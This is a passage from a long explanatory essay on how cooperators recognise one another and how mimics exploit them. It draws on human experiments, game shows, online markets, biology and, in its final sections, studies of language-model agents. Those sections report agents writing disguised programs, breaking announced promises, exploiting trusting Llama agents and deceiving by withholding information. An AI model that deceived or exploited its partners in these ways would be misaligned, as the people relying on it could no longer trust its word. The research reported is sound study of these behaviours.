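With these numbers, the option only moves income from defectors to cooperators, because the average over both groups stays at 2.25. A higher payoff for declining, such as 2.2, would also raise the average.

The option not to play protects cooperators from defectors who think everyone is like them, but it does little to stop a mimic who understands how cooperators think. A defector who realised that only cooperators were agreeing to play could join in and average 3.5 instead of 2.

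In theory, the option to leave can also harm a group. Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, so the same outside offer should tempt cooperators away first. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) tested this prediction in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* and found that cooperators did not leave more often than defectors.

### Competing to be chosen

When people can choose among several partners, the potential partners can compete for a reputation for generosity. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes an experiment by Pat Barclay and Robb Willer (2007) in which two people could each donate up to $10, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person then played with one of the two, who was picked at random in some conditions and by the third person in another. People gave more when the third person would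 choose between them than when the third person would only learn what they had given.

*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports a later experiment that did not reproduce this increase. The paper suggests that the reward for being chosen may explain the difference. Barclay and Willer's chosen partners received new money to play with, whereas chosen partners in the later experiment received only what the chooser decided to send, which could be nothing. People may compete to look generous only when being chosen reliably benefits them.

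People who can choose their partners reward generosity. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) asked people to choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. People preferred the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change. According to the review *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, people also trust charity donors more and choose them more often as partners, and in many studies the donors were more cooperative.

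But people who give more because someone is choosing a partner may give less once the choice is made. *Cooperating to show that you care* points out that a costly signal can stay honest even if everyone gives up the same amount to send it, as long as honest people benefit more from it. A lasting partnership can provide that larger benefit. In a single meeting, a trusted mimic gains 4 points and a trusted cooperator gains 2. Over three rounds, the cooperator gains 6, while a mimic who cheats at once and then faces defection still gains only 4. Giving up 5 points to send the signal is therefore worthwhile only for the cooperator. However, a mimic who waits until the last round to cheat gains 8, so the signal is worthwhile for him too.

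Generosity may therefore reveal patience more than kindness. In the 2026 model from *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, patient people are more likely both to contribute to a collective project and to repay trust later, so observers can treat a contribution as evidence of trustworthiness. The contribution is informative because the contributor gives something up, not because others benefit, so displays of loyalty that require a sacrifice but help nobody can serve as the same evidence.

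There is some evidence that calculating people compete in this way. Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Kill them with kindness*, surveyed 103 women and found that those who reported more competitive kindness scored much higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, so it can't show whether the women's partners lost by trusting them.

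*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* tested whether competition for partners also encourages people to lie about their rivals. Participants contributed to a shared fund and then exchanged messages about one another, which could be false. The chance of being selected increased contributions and made gossip more honest, and cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors did.

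### Who earns more from a good record?

Someone who helps in public may want to help, or may want to be seen helping. In most reputation experiments, every act of help also improves the helper's record, so researchers can't tell these motives apart. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) separated them in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* by hiding half of the records.

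They had 80 students in Zurich play in groups of 16 for 80 rounds. In each round, the computer paired the students at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could give up 6 points so that the other received 15. A student's record showed how often she had helped in her last five turns as donor. Each student had a public record for 40 rounds and a private one for the other 40, and everyone knew this from the start. These are the percentages of donors who helped:

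| | Recipient's record is public | Recipient's record is private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's record is public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's record is private** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when others could see their record. Yet almost a third helped even when their own record and the recipient's were both private, and donors with private records gave more help to people with better public records. These donors had nothing to gain by being selective, so some people reward a good reputation for its own sake, which gives even people who don't do this a reason to build one.

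Engelmann and Fischbacher calculated how much a student could expect to earn per round by keeping up a particular public record. Given the costs and benefits of helping, their figures imply how often people with each record received help:

| Times helped in last five turns | Expected profit per round (points) | Implied chance of receiving help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 30% |
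| 3 | 1.39 | 43% |
| 4 | 2.42 | 64% |
| 5 | 1.92 | 66% |

The most profitable record was four acts of help out of five, because the fifth added almost nothing to a student's chance of receiving help. Students seem to have worked this out. The most common record was four when records were public and zero when they were private. Students with public records helped more when their record fell below four and less when it rose above four, while students with private records did neither.

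Of the 80 students, 43 helped at least twice as often when their record was public as when it was private. Engelmann and Fischbacher call these students strongly strategic, and 20 of them never helped in private. Separately, the researchers classed 39 students as reciprocal because they clearly gave more help to people with better records.

Students who were strongly strategic and not reciprocal earned the most, averaging 1.23 times their session's average payoff. That was about 78% more than reciprocal students who were not strongly strategic, whose help was the most sincere and who averaged only 0.69 times the session's payoff. The advantage of being strategic was statistically significant, but the advantage of not being reciprocal was not.

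Much of this gap probably comes from the private rounds. A student could expect to be the donor in 20 of them, so one who always helped would give up 120 points, or 12 Swiss francs. Average earnings were 29.36 francs, including the 10 that everyone started with. A strategic student saved the 12 francs without risk, because nobody else could find out how she behaved in private and the computer cleared all records at the changeover. The experiment measures how much a calculating person gains when she can hide her private conduct completely. She would gain less if some of it became known.

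Helping fell only in the last two rounds, and almost all of the drop came from strongly strategic students with public records. This timing also fits the theory that a selfish player imitates a cooperator until near the end.

Of the 20 calculating students who never helped in private, 8 were also reciprocal, so they gave other people a reason to behave well. The other 12 based their help on their own record and ignored the recipient's. Engelmann and Fischbacher argue that, if success determined which types spread, people like these 12 would replace the others and eventually undermine cooperation, because fewer and fewer donors would reward a good record. They suggest that cooperation might survive if records also showed whether someone had refused to help a freeloader or a good partner.

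### Cooperating without checking the cost

The Zurich students' records showed whether they had helped, but not how they had decided, which people often care about too. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with what they call the envelope game.

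In each round, the first player receives an envelope that contains the size of her temptation to defect, which is usually low but occasionally high. She can open it before she decides whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then either continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is some chance of another round.

Suppose cooperation gives each player 2 points per round. Defecting gives the first player 4 points when the temptation is low, which happens 80% of the time, and 20 when it is high. The second player loses 10 points from a defection in either case. If the second player continues, there is an 80% chance of another round, so lasting cooperation is worth 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 points, to each player.

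A player who looks will defect when she sees 20, because that is more than the relationship is worth. The second player then averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10, or −0.4 points a round, so he would rather avoid her. A player who doesn't look cooperates every time, because defecting would give her 7.2 points on average, less than the 10 the relationship is worth. If she cooperates without looking and the second player leaves anyone who looks, neither can gain by changing strategy.

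Hoffman and colleagues prove that, in general, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium when the value of the relationship is at least the average temptation. Cooperation by someone who looks is an equilibrium only when that value is at least the highest temptation. Whether someone looks therefore matters when the value lies between the two, as it does here. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the payoffs. When they simulated populations that learned or evolved from random starting points, cooperation without looking emerged in many of them, so nobody has to work out the strategy consciously, and a feeling that it is wrong to calculate would be enough.

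A single cooperative act reveals less about a player than seeing that she cooperated without checking how strong the temptation to defect was. Suppose that half of all first players cooperate without opening the envelope that shows the temptation, while the rest open it and cooperate only when the temptation is low, which it is 80% of the time. After one cooperative act, an observer who can't see whether the player looked should put the chance that she didn't at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. An observer who sees her leave the envelope closed can be certain that she would have cooperated even if the temptation had been high.

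The theory is less useful for one-off exchanges. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015) analyses a version in which the second player decides whether to leave before the first player makes her only move. Because nothing happens afterwards, the first player will cooperate without looking only if cooperating gives her at least as much on average as defecting. In the stamp swap, defecting always gives her more, so the second player wouldn't be reassured that she doesn't know the exact temptation.

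### The experimental evidence

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, people could choose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Others trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were more trustworthy.

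A larger study has since cast doubt on part of this. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 papers. They tested Jordan and colleagues' result on 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original, and did not find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* in FORRT's replication database lists this as the only attempt to replicate the study and records it as a failure. Holzmeister and colleagues did not test the other findings in Jordan and colleagues' paper, so those could still be correct.

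Other work supports the claim that people trust those who don't calculate. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five experiments in which people decided whether to help or punish someone, with their decision process either visible or hidden. Helpers seemed trustworthy when they ignored the personal cost, but punishers did not. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged someone who returned a lost wallet more favourably if she returned it without hesitation.

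### Can people fake not calculating?

In the envelope game, the second player always knows whether the first has looked. If the first player could look secretly, cooperating when the temptation was low and defecting when it was high, she would average 15.6 points in the earlier example, instead of the 10 she gets by never looking. To make secret looking unprofitable, the second player would have to detect it and leave with a probability of at least 31% in each round.

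He might also keep trusting people long after many of them had learned to look secretly. He gains 10 points from a genuine partner and loses only about 1.1 to a secret looker, because he benefits from her cooperation until the temptation is high. He therefore does better by staying than by leaving as long as fewer than 90% of those who appear not to look are secret lookers.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that people can detect calculation because someone who deliberates takes longer to answer, has larger pupils and a faster heart rate, and sometimes blushes or stammers. These signs may expose someone who calculates on the spot, but are much less likely to expose someone who calculated beforehand and has an answer ready.

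A person can also refuse to look when she expects the temptation to be small, and calculate carefully in other situations. Observers have no pretence to detect, because she really hasn't looked. Jordan and colleagues' finding that people calculate less when observed, if correct, suggests that some of them do this to impress observers. The uncalculating cooperators in those experiments were still more trustworthy on average, so not calculating remained an informative sign. But the participants had little time to learn how to exploit it, and the experiments don't show whether it would remain informative among people who had learned to.

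## Observations of signals and cheats outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment rarely gain much by faking a signal. On *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009, a convincing liar could win tens of thousands of pounds. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked briefly, then each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they got half each. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

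### Who splits and who steals

In *Split or Steal?*, the economists van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes, with an average jackpot of £13,416. Overall, 52.8% of finalists split. Both finalists split in 31% of episodes, one split and the other stole in 44%, and both stole in 25%.

Contestants who split had a partner who also split 58% of the time, compared with 47% for those who stole. These figures imply that splitters took home about 29% of the jackpot on average and thieves about 47%. Stealing would have earned no more than splitting only if thieves' partners had split at most half as often as splitters' partners. Even the small difference between the partners may have nothing to do with recognition, since both finalists were playing for the same jackpot and people split more often when it was small.

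When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73% of contestants split. The rate fell to about 45% for larger jackpots, but stayed roughly level above about £1,500. Larger jackpots therefore exposed some people as defectors, but nearly half of contestants still split.

However, a contestant can split without having a cooperative disposition. If she expects her opponent to steal, she will get nothing whatever she does, so she may as well split and look kind on television. The finalists also do not represent the public, because producers chose applicants after auditions and the contestants voted two of the four out before the final.

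In those earlier rounds, each contestant had to describe the hidden contents of some golden balls, which contained either cash or a penalty that could shrink the jackpot. Of the finalists, 41% had lied in the first round and 36% in the second, and everyone soon learned who had lied. Van den Assem and colleagues found that past lies predicted neither whether a finalist would steal nor how her opponent treated her. They suggest that contestants regarded these lies as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that liars received less cooperation, but only if they had told a certain type of lie.

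Finalists were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off the show, although only 28 were in this position.

### Promises and evasions

Just over half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who didn't. No other trait or action that van den Assem and colleagues examined predicted the choice as well. In theory, such a promise should give an opponent no information, because nothing holds the finalist to it.

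Some contestants apparently dislike telling an outright lie, even when they are willing to steal. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) uses this idea to classify contestants' statements. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I came here to split" only implies a promise, and "I'll split if you do" attaches a condition. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split. Those who steal after making such a statement can tell themselves it was true, which they can't do after saying "I will split".

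An explicit promise is therefore an unusual costly signal. Making one takes no money, but it is harder for a thief who dislikes lying than for someone who means to keep the promise. A thief who doesn't mind lying can still make one.

Contestants' warmth was a much worse guide to whether they would cooperate than their wording was. In a sample of 430 *Golden Balls* contestants, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that those who used more positive language than the median were 33% more likely to steal than those who used less. Burton-Chellew and West found that physical contact between the finalists was associated with less cooperation.

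A similar Dutch show reveals what happens when someone else prompts the promise. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, studied 138 players in 69 episodes, of whom 43% chose to share. The presenter sometimes asked a player outright whether he would share, and the players almost invariably said yes. The researchers also paid 169 people, mostly students, to watch some of the episodes and estimate how likely each player was to share:

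| What the player said | Players | Percentage who shared | Viewers' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised without being asked | 45 | 73% | 55% |
| Promised when the presenter asked | 19 | 26% | 52% |
| Made no promise | 74 | 28% | 50% |

Nearly all players promised to share when the presenter asked, so the promise could not be used to identify the honest ones. Players who promised because they were asked were no more likely to share than those who promised nothing.

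Predicting that players would share if, and only if, they volunteered a promise would have been right about 72% of the time. This rule has an odds ratio of about 7.1, compared with 2.19 for the predictions made by participants in the laboratory experiments. With the common payoffs, it would just satisfy Gauthier's condition if nearly everyone were constrained, but not if only half the population were. These figures overstate the rule's accuracy because it was tested on the same players whose behaviour suggested it.

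The rule might also stop working if people used it. On *Golden Balls*, contestants were no more likely, and possibly slightly less likely, to split with an opponent who had promised to split. A false promise therefore gained a thief nothing, which may partly explain why so many thieves didn't make one. If contestants had started to reward explicit promises, thieves would have had more reason to lie despite their dislike of lying.

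### What viewers could tell

On average, viewers of the Dutch show rated the chance of sharing only 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who didn't. When Belot and colleagues treated each estimate as a simple yes or no, viewers were right 52% of the time. Viewers knew whether many of the clues made sharing more or less likely, but gave them too little weight. For example, women were almost 20 points more likely to share than men, but viewers put the difference at 8 points.

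Viewers also trusted players more after seeing them. On average, viewers estimated that 43% of players across the whole show shared, which was exactly right, but their estimates for the individual players they watched averaged 52%.

Viewers couldn't distinguish true from false promises when players volunteered them. They seemed to do better when the presenter surprised a player with a question, which is plausible because a liar has no time to prepare. After hearing the answer, viewers raised their estimates by 10 points for players who were telling the truth and lowered them by 4 for those who were lying. But only about five players answered truthfully, and viewers may simply have liked those five.

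Practice with feedback did not help viewers of *Golden Balls* guess what contestants had chosen. After each of 20 clips, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some viewers the contestant's choice. These viewers were right 51.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for viewers who received no feedback. Viewers who watched with the sound off did no better than chance, so whatever little the others detected probably came from what contestants said or how they said it.

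### Sellers who build a good name and spend it

Unlike game-show contestants, who meet once, online sellers can earn trust over years and then betray it. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, reconstructed the feedback histories of sellers on the auction site eBay. A seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before his first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Further negative ratings arrived about 25% faster, although each hurt sales much less than the first.

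Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their career average. One possible explanation is that sellers who plan to quit stop protecting a reputation they will soon not need. But a seller who is going bankrupt or losing interest may also post parcels late, and bad ratings may themselves drive sellers away. It is impossible to tell from the histories how many sellers planned a betrayal from the start.

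A good reputation raises prices modestly. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots sold under his own name. Keeping the postcards from one sale after being paid would have gained him about as much as his reputation earned him over a dozen sales.

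Other sellers pay for good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Typically, the reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded her. Because she had bought the product, her review looked like any other customer's.

Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. When the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the sellers were using fake reviews to sell poor products, not to get good new ones noticed. Real customers' reviews eventually corrected the ratings, which limited the deception, but those customers had already bought the products.

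Faking becomes less common when it costs more. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could. Hotels with close competitors had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, as would be expected if some of those competitors were writing them. They couldn't identify any individual review as fake, so they inferred the fraud from the difference between the two sites. This method would miss a hotel that faked reviews equally well on both.

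### Signals that are part of the cooperative act

A reviewer can call any product "excellent", whatever its quality. Some organisms recognise cooperators by a signal that is more closely tied to cooperation than that word is to quality.

Yeast cells with an active FLO1 gene make a protein that sticks to other cells, so they form clumps. Smukalla and colleagues (2008), in *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation in Budding Yeast*, found that clumping protects the cells from alcohol and other harmful chemicals. Making the protein slows a cell's growth, so a cell that sheltered in the clump without making it would do better than its neighbours. But cells with the protein stick more strongly to one another than to cells without it, whether or not the rest of their genes are similar, so many of the cells that don't make it are left outside the clump.

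This is a green beard in which the protein is both the signal and the cooperative act. A mutant that stopped making the protein would save resources but could no longer hold on to the clump as well. To cheat, it would need a different surface that held on just as well and took fewer resources to make.

In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, this protection depends on the surface the cells are on. When food runs out, thousands of amoebae gather into a single body. About a fifth of them die forming a stalk that lifts the rest, which become spores. In *Single-Gene Greenbeard Effects in the Social Amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (2003), Queller and colleagues mixed normal amoebae with mutants that lacked an adhesion protein. On soil, the normal cells pulled one another into the group and left many of the mutants behind, but on smooth laboratory agar the mutants got in and produced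 more than their share of the spores.

The protein therefore guarantees only that a cell will stick to the group. The stalk forms later, and an amoeba that has joined the group can still avoid helping to form it. Biologists have found mutants that do this, including one that forms few spores on its own but many when other amoebae form the stalk.

Amoebae also use a pair of genes, tgrB1 and tgrC1, whose proteins bind to each other. *Self-Recognition in Social Amoebae Is Mediated by Allelic Pairs of Tiger Genes* (Hirose et al., 2011) showed that cells need compatible versions of these genes to recognise each other. The genes vary greatly between strains, so a cheat that can join one strain will be excluded by most others. This keeps any one cheat from spreading far, but it doesn't exclude cheats that arise within a strain, because they already have compatible genes.

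These cells don't make decisions. A yeast cell can't cooperate for years while it waits for a more rewarding chance to cheat, and it can't learn a new way to cheat by watching another cell. Its signal has to stay reliable when mutation produces cheats, whereas a human signal also has to stay reliable when people plan to deceive.

### Why mimics stay rare on a coral reef

Cleaner wrasse are small striped fish that eat parasites off larger fish, which hold still and let them approach. The bluestriped fangblenny can take on the colours of a young cleaner wrasse, but it bites off pieces of the larger fish's skin and fin. This deception is possible because the stripes have no physical connection to cleaning, so a fish can display them without being a cleaner.

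Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-Dependent Success of Aggressive Mimics in a Cleaning Symbiosis*, found that the fangblenny's attacks succeeded less often where mimics were more common relative to real cleaners. A fish that meets mimics only occasionally still benefits from trusting the stripes, because it needs its parasites removed, but it has more reason to be wary where mimics are common. This resembles McNally and Jackson's model, in which deception becomes less effective as it spreads.

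Victims also fight back. Bshary and Bshary (2010), in *Self-Serving Punishment of a Common Enemy Creates a Public Good in Reef Fishes*, found that when a fish chased a fangblenny that had bitten it, the fangblenny was more likely to attack a different species next. The chase benefits the victim's own species, but the mimic continues to attack other fish.

A fish that correctly identifies a cleaner wrasse may still be cheated. Cleaners prefer the nutritious mucus on a client's skin to its parasites, and they cheat by biting off the mucus. In experiments by Bshary and Grutter (*Image Scoring and Cooperation in a Cleaner Fish Mutualism*, 2006), client fish spent more time near cleaners they had seen cooperating, and cleaners could learn to feed more cooperatively when other clients were watching.

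## Experiments with AI agents that judge or read each other

Client fish and game-show contestants have to infer a partner's disposition from outward signs. An AI agent can instead write a program to play on its behalf and show that program to its partner. This lets researchers test what happens in program games when players can misread code. Most of the agents in these experiments are large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code to produce both.

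### Predicting cooperation from code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on code with all comments removed and the strategies' names disguised. It was still right 84% of the time with nearly every name in the code replaced by random characters, so it wasn't just recognising labels such as "tit-for-tat". Reasoning step by step helped weaker models a great deal. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40% to 80% on the original code.

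Judges this accurate would easily meet Gauthier's condition. If they were equally accurate about constrained and straightforward maximisers, and judged independently, 88% accuracy would put *p*/*q* at about 6.5. With the common payoffs, constraint then does better than straightforward maximisation once about a tenth of the population is constrained, or about a sixth at 84% accuracy. People who have talked to a stranger reach a *p*/*q* of only about 1.0.

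But the models had an easier task than those people. A strategy counted as cooperative if it cooperated with an unconditional cooperator for ten rounds, regardless of what it would do against a defector or after the tenth round. Its author had also written it to play the game, not to mislead someone reading the code. The models were also significantly worse at judging programs that make random choices, and a program could use random choices to cheat only occasionally, like Hume's knave. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better both at reading code and at writing code that misleads.

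### Programs that agents write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw its opponent's program from the previous stage and wrote a new program of its own. The two new programs then played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code.

Each agent received one of three instructions. Payoff-seekers were told only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score by cooperating whenever possible, without deceiving or harming their opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead their opponent when it helped their score, including through how they wrote their code.

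The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents, which the other two kinds exploited moderately. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only kind to write misleading programs with any frequency, but they did not clearly outscore their opponents.

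In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to write a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to disguise it with harmless-looking names, a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a simple rule. The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comment, so a careful reader could have seen what it did. The opponent's previous program hadn't examined how its rival made decisions, so the disguise may have made no difference.

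The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when agents relied more on what had happened in earlier games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat. Cooperation there could therefore depend on the threat of retaliation, and the experiment provides little evidence about one-off exchanges like the stamp swap.

The researchers also simulated selection, with each type of agent becoming more or less common according to what it had earned against the others. Payoff-seekers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The deceptive agents were allowed to deceive but weren't told to defect, so they may still have cooperated with each other a good deal.

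In a separate test, two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies would have defected throughout, unless the two happened to be identical. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, so similarity may have contributed little to the result.

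A 2020 study by Adrian Hutter found that whether transparent learning agents come to cooperate depends on the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they learned to cooperate when each took account of how its own play would affect what the other learned. They had much more trouble in the game of chicken, where each player does best if the other backs down. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast their work with Hutter's, which they describe as showing that transparent learning agents do not converge to cooperation, but that description leaves out the prisoner's dilemma result.

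### Cooperation without shared code

An AI agent rarely gives its partners a program that determines everything it will do. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a short program, so its partners usually have to judge it by what it says and does.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. When the models played each other only once, all the recent ones almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, so these results don't show how the models would behave without that instruction.

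The researchers then added one of four arrangements to each game:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent record.
- **A mediator:** players can hand their decision to a third party that follows published rules, such as cooperating only if everyone has handed over their decision.
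- **A contract:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In this table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoff after simulated selection had made the more successful models more common:

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
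|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The two most successful arrangements, mediation and contracts, don't require anyone to recognise a cooperative disposition. A mediator, like the shared computer in Tennenholtz's program games, can make one player's cooperation conditional on the other's. But players need a mediator they can trust or a way to enforce the contract.

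The models cooperated much less when partners changed, even though they could see each other's records. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. The students in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, by contrast, gave more help to people with better records. The models did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

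Giving the models more information slightly worsened the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, even though players then have less reason to protect their reputations. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. If so, better models might use the same records more effectively.

### Promises that models break

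Human contestants who volunteered a promise to share were much more likely to share, even though cheap talk should reveal nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models keep their word in six kinds of one-shot game. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice.

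The models went against their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for the most reliable model to 68% for the least. The researchers had written the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke. Many of the broken promises were harmless. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense.

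A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own promises. Groups of five played for ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 62% in another. An observer who had seen Claude play only the game in which it broke none would have judged it perfectly reliable.

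### Who exploits whom in mixed groups

One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets 3 points if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 points and the others get 1.8 each.

Groups made up entirely of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of their announcements but still averaged 2.99, close to full cooperation, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. An agent can therefore break a promise without exploiting its partners.

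Llama agents did badly when the group was mixed. These are the averages for a single agent that announced its choice first, including some that appear in Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis that covers both studies:

| Single agent | Other four | Single agent's average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
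| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A single Claude agent among Llama agents got twice the payoff it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while the Llama agents did slightly worse than if everyone had defected. Claude's position was like that of a mimic among cooperators who don't recognise it. When Llama was outnumbered, the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish about a third of the time among GPT agents and about half the time among Claude agents.

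Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. That would explain why hearing more announcements did not help Llama. When it announced last, after hearing the other four, its average fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The gaps were much smaller in the other five games, where one player's cooperation benefits a defector less directly.

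The exploitation lasted for all ten rounds, although every agent saw what the others had announced and ordered. After each round, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. In one arrangement, Llama's average rating of the Claude agents rose from 2.08 to 3.27 while they were exploiting it. Shi attributes the rise to Claude's announcements becoming more accurate, because Claude had started to admit that it would order the expensive dish.

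In groups of GPT and Claude agents, trust ratings likewise rose to about 4 while every agent defected in every round. The ratings seem to have measured honesty instead of cooperation, since an agent that announces it will defect and then does so is being honest.

### Deception by saying nothing

Agents can also mislead their partners by withholding information. Shi tested this in a simulation with no payoff table and no required announcements. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered food, water and gold around a shared settlement that would die if its food or water ran out. Each agent saw only its own region, wrote a private plan every round and could send messages to the others.

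In some groups, every agent's private goal was to keep the settlement alive, while in others it was to finish with the most resources.

| | Cooperative goals | Competitive goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages per agent per round** | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| **Checkable messages that were deceptive** | 29% | 22% |
| **Turns with planned deception** | 5% | 25% |

The competitive agents would look more honest if judged only by their messages, but they sent half as many, and their plans show that they often kept quiet on purpose. Across all the groups in the study, 61% to 93% of the turns with planned deception contained no deceptive message.

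The figure for cooperative agents probably overstates their dishonesty. Shi counted a message as deceptive if it didn't match what the sender had personally seen, so an agent that passed on another agent's true report about a distant region counted as making it up. The comparison of planned deception is more informative, although it depends on another language model's reading of the agents' private plans.

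### Keeping track of a partner's character

Llama's rising trust in its exploiters suggests that agents might do better if they rated their partners on more than honesty. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues had agents rate their partners on eight traits after each interaction and give evidence for each rating. Four of the traits concern a partner's intentions, including trustworthiness and willingness to collaborate, and the other four concern its competence. The agents then used these ratings to decide what to do next.

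The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, against scripted partners over 50 rounds. Each partner had a fixed probability of choosing to cooperate and a fixed probability of carrying out its choice successfully. The table shows how well the model identified cooperative partners, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cooperators and false identifications:

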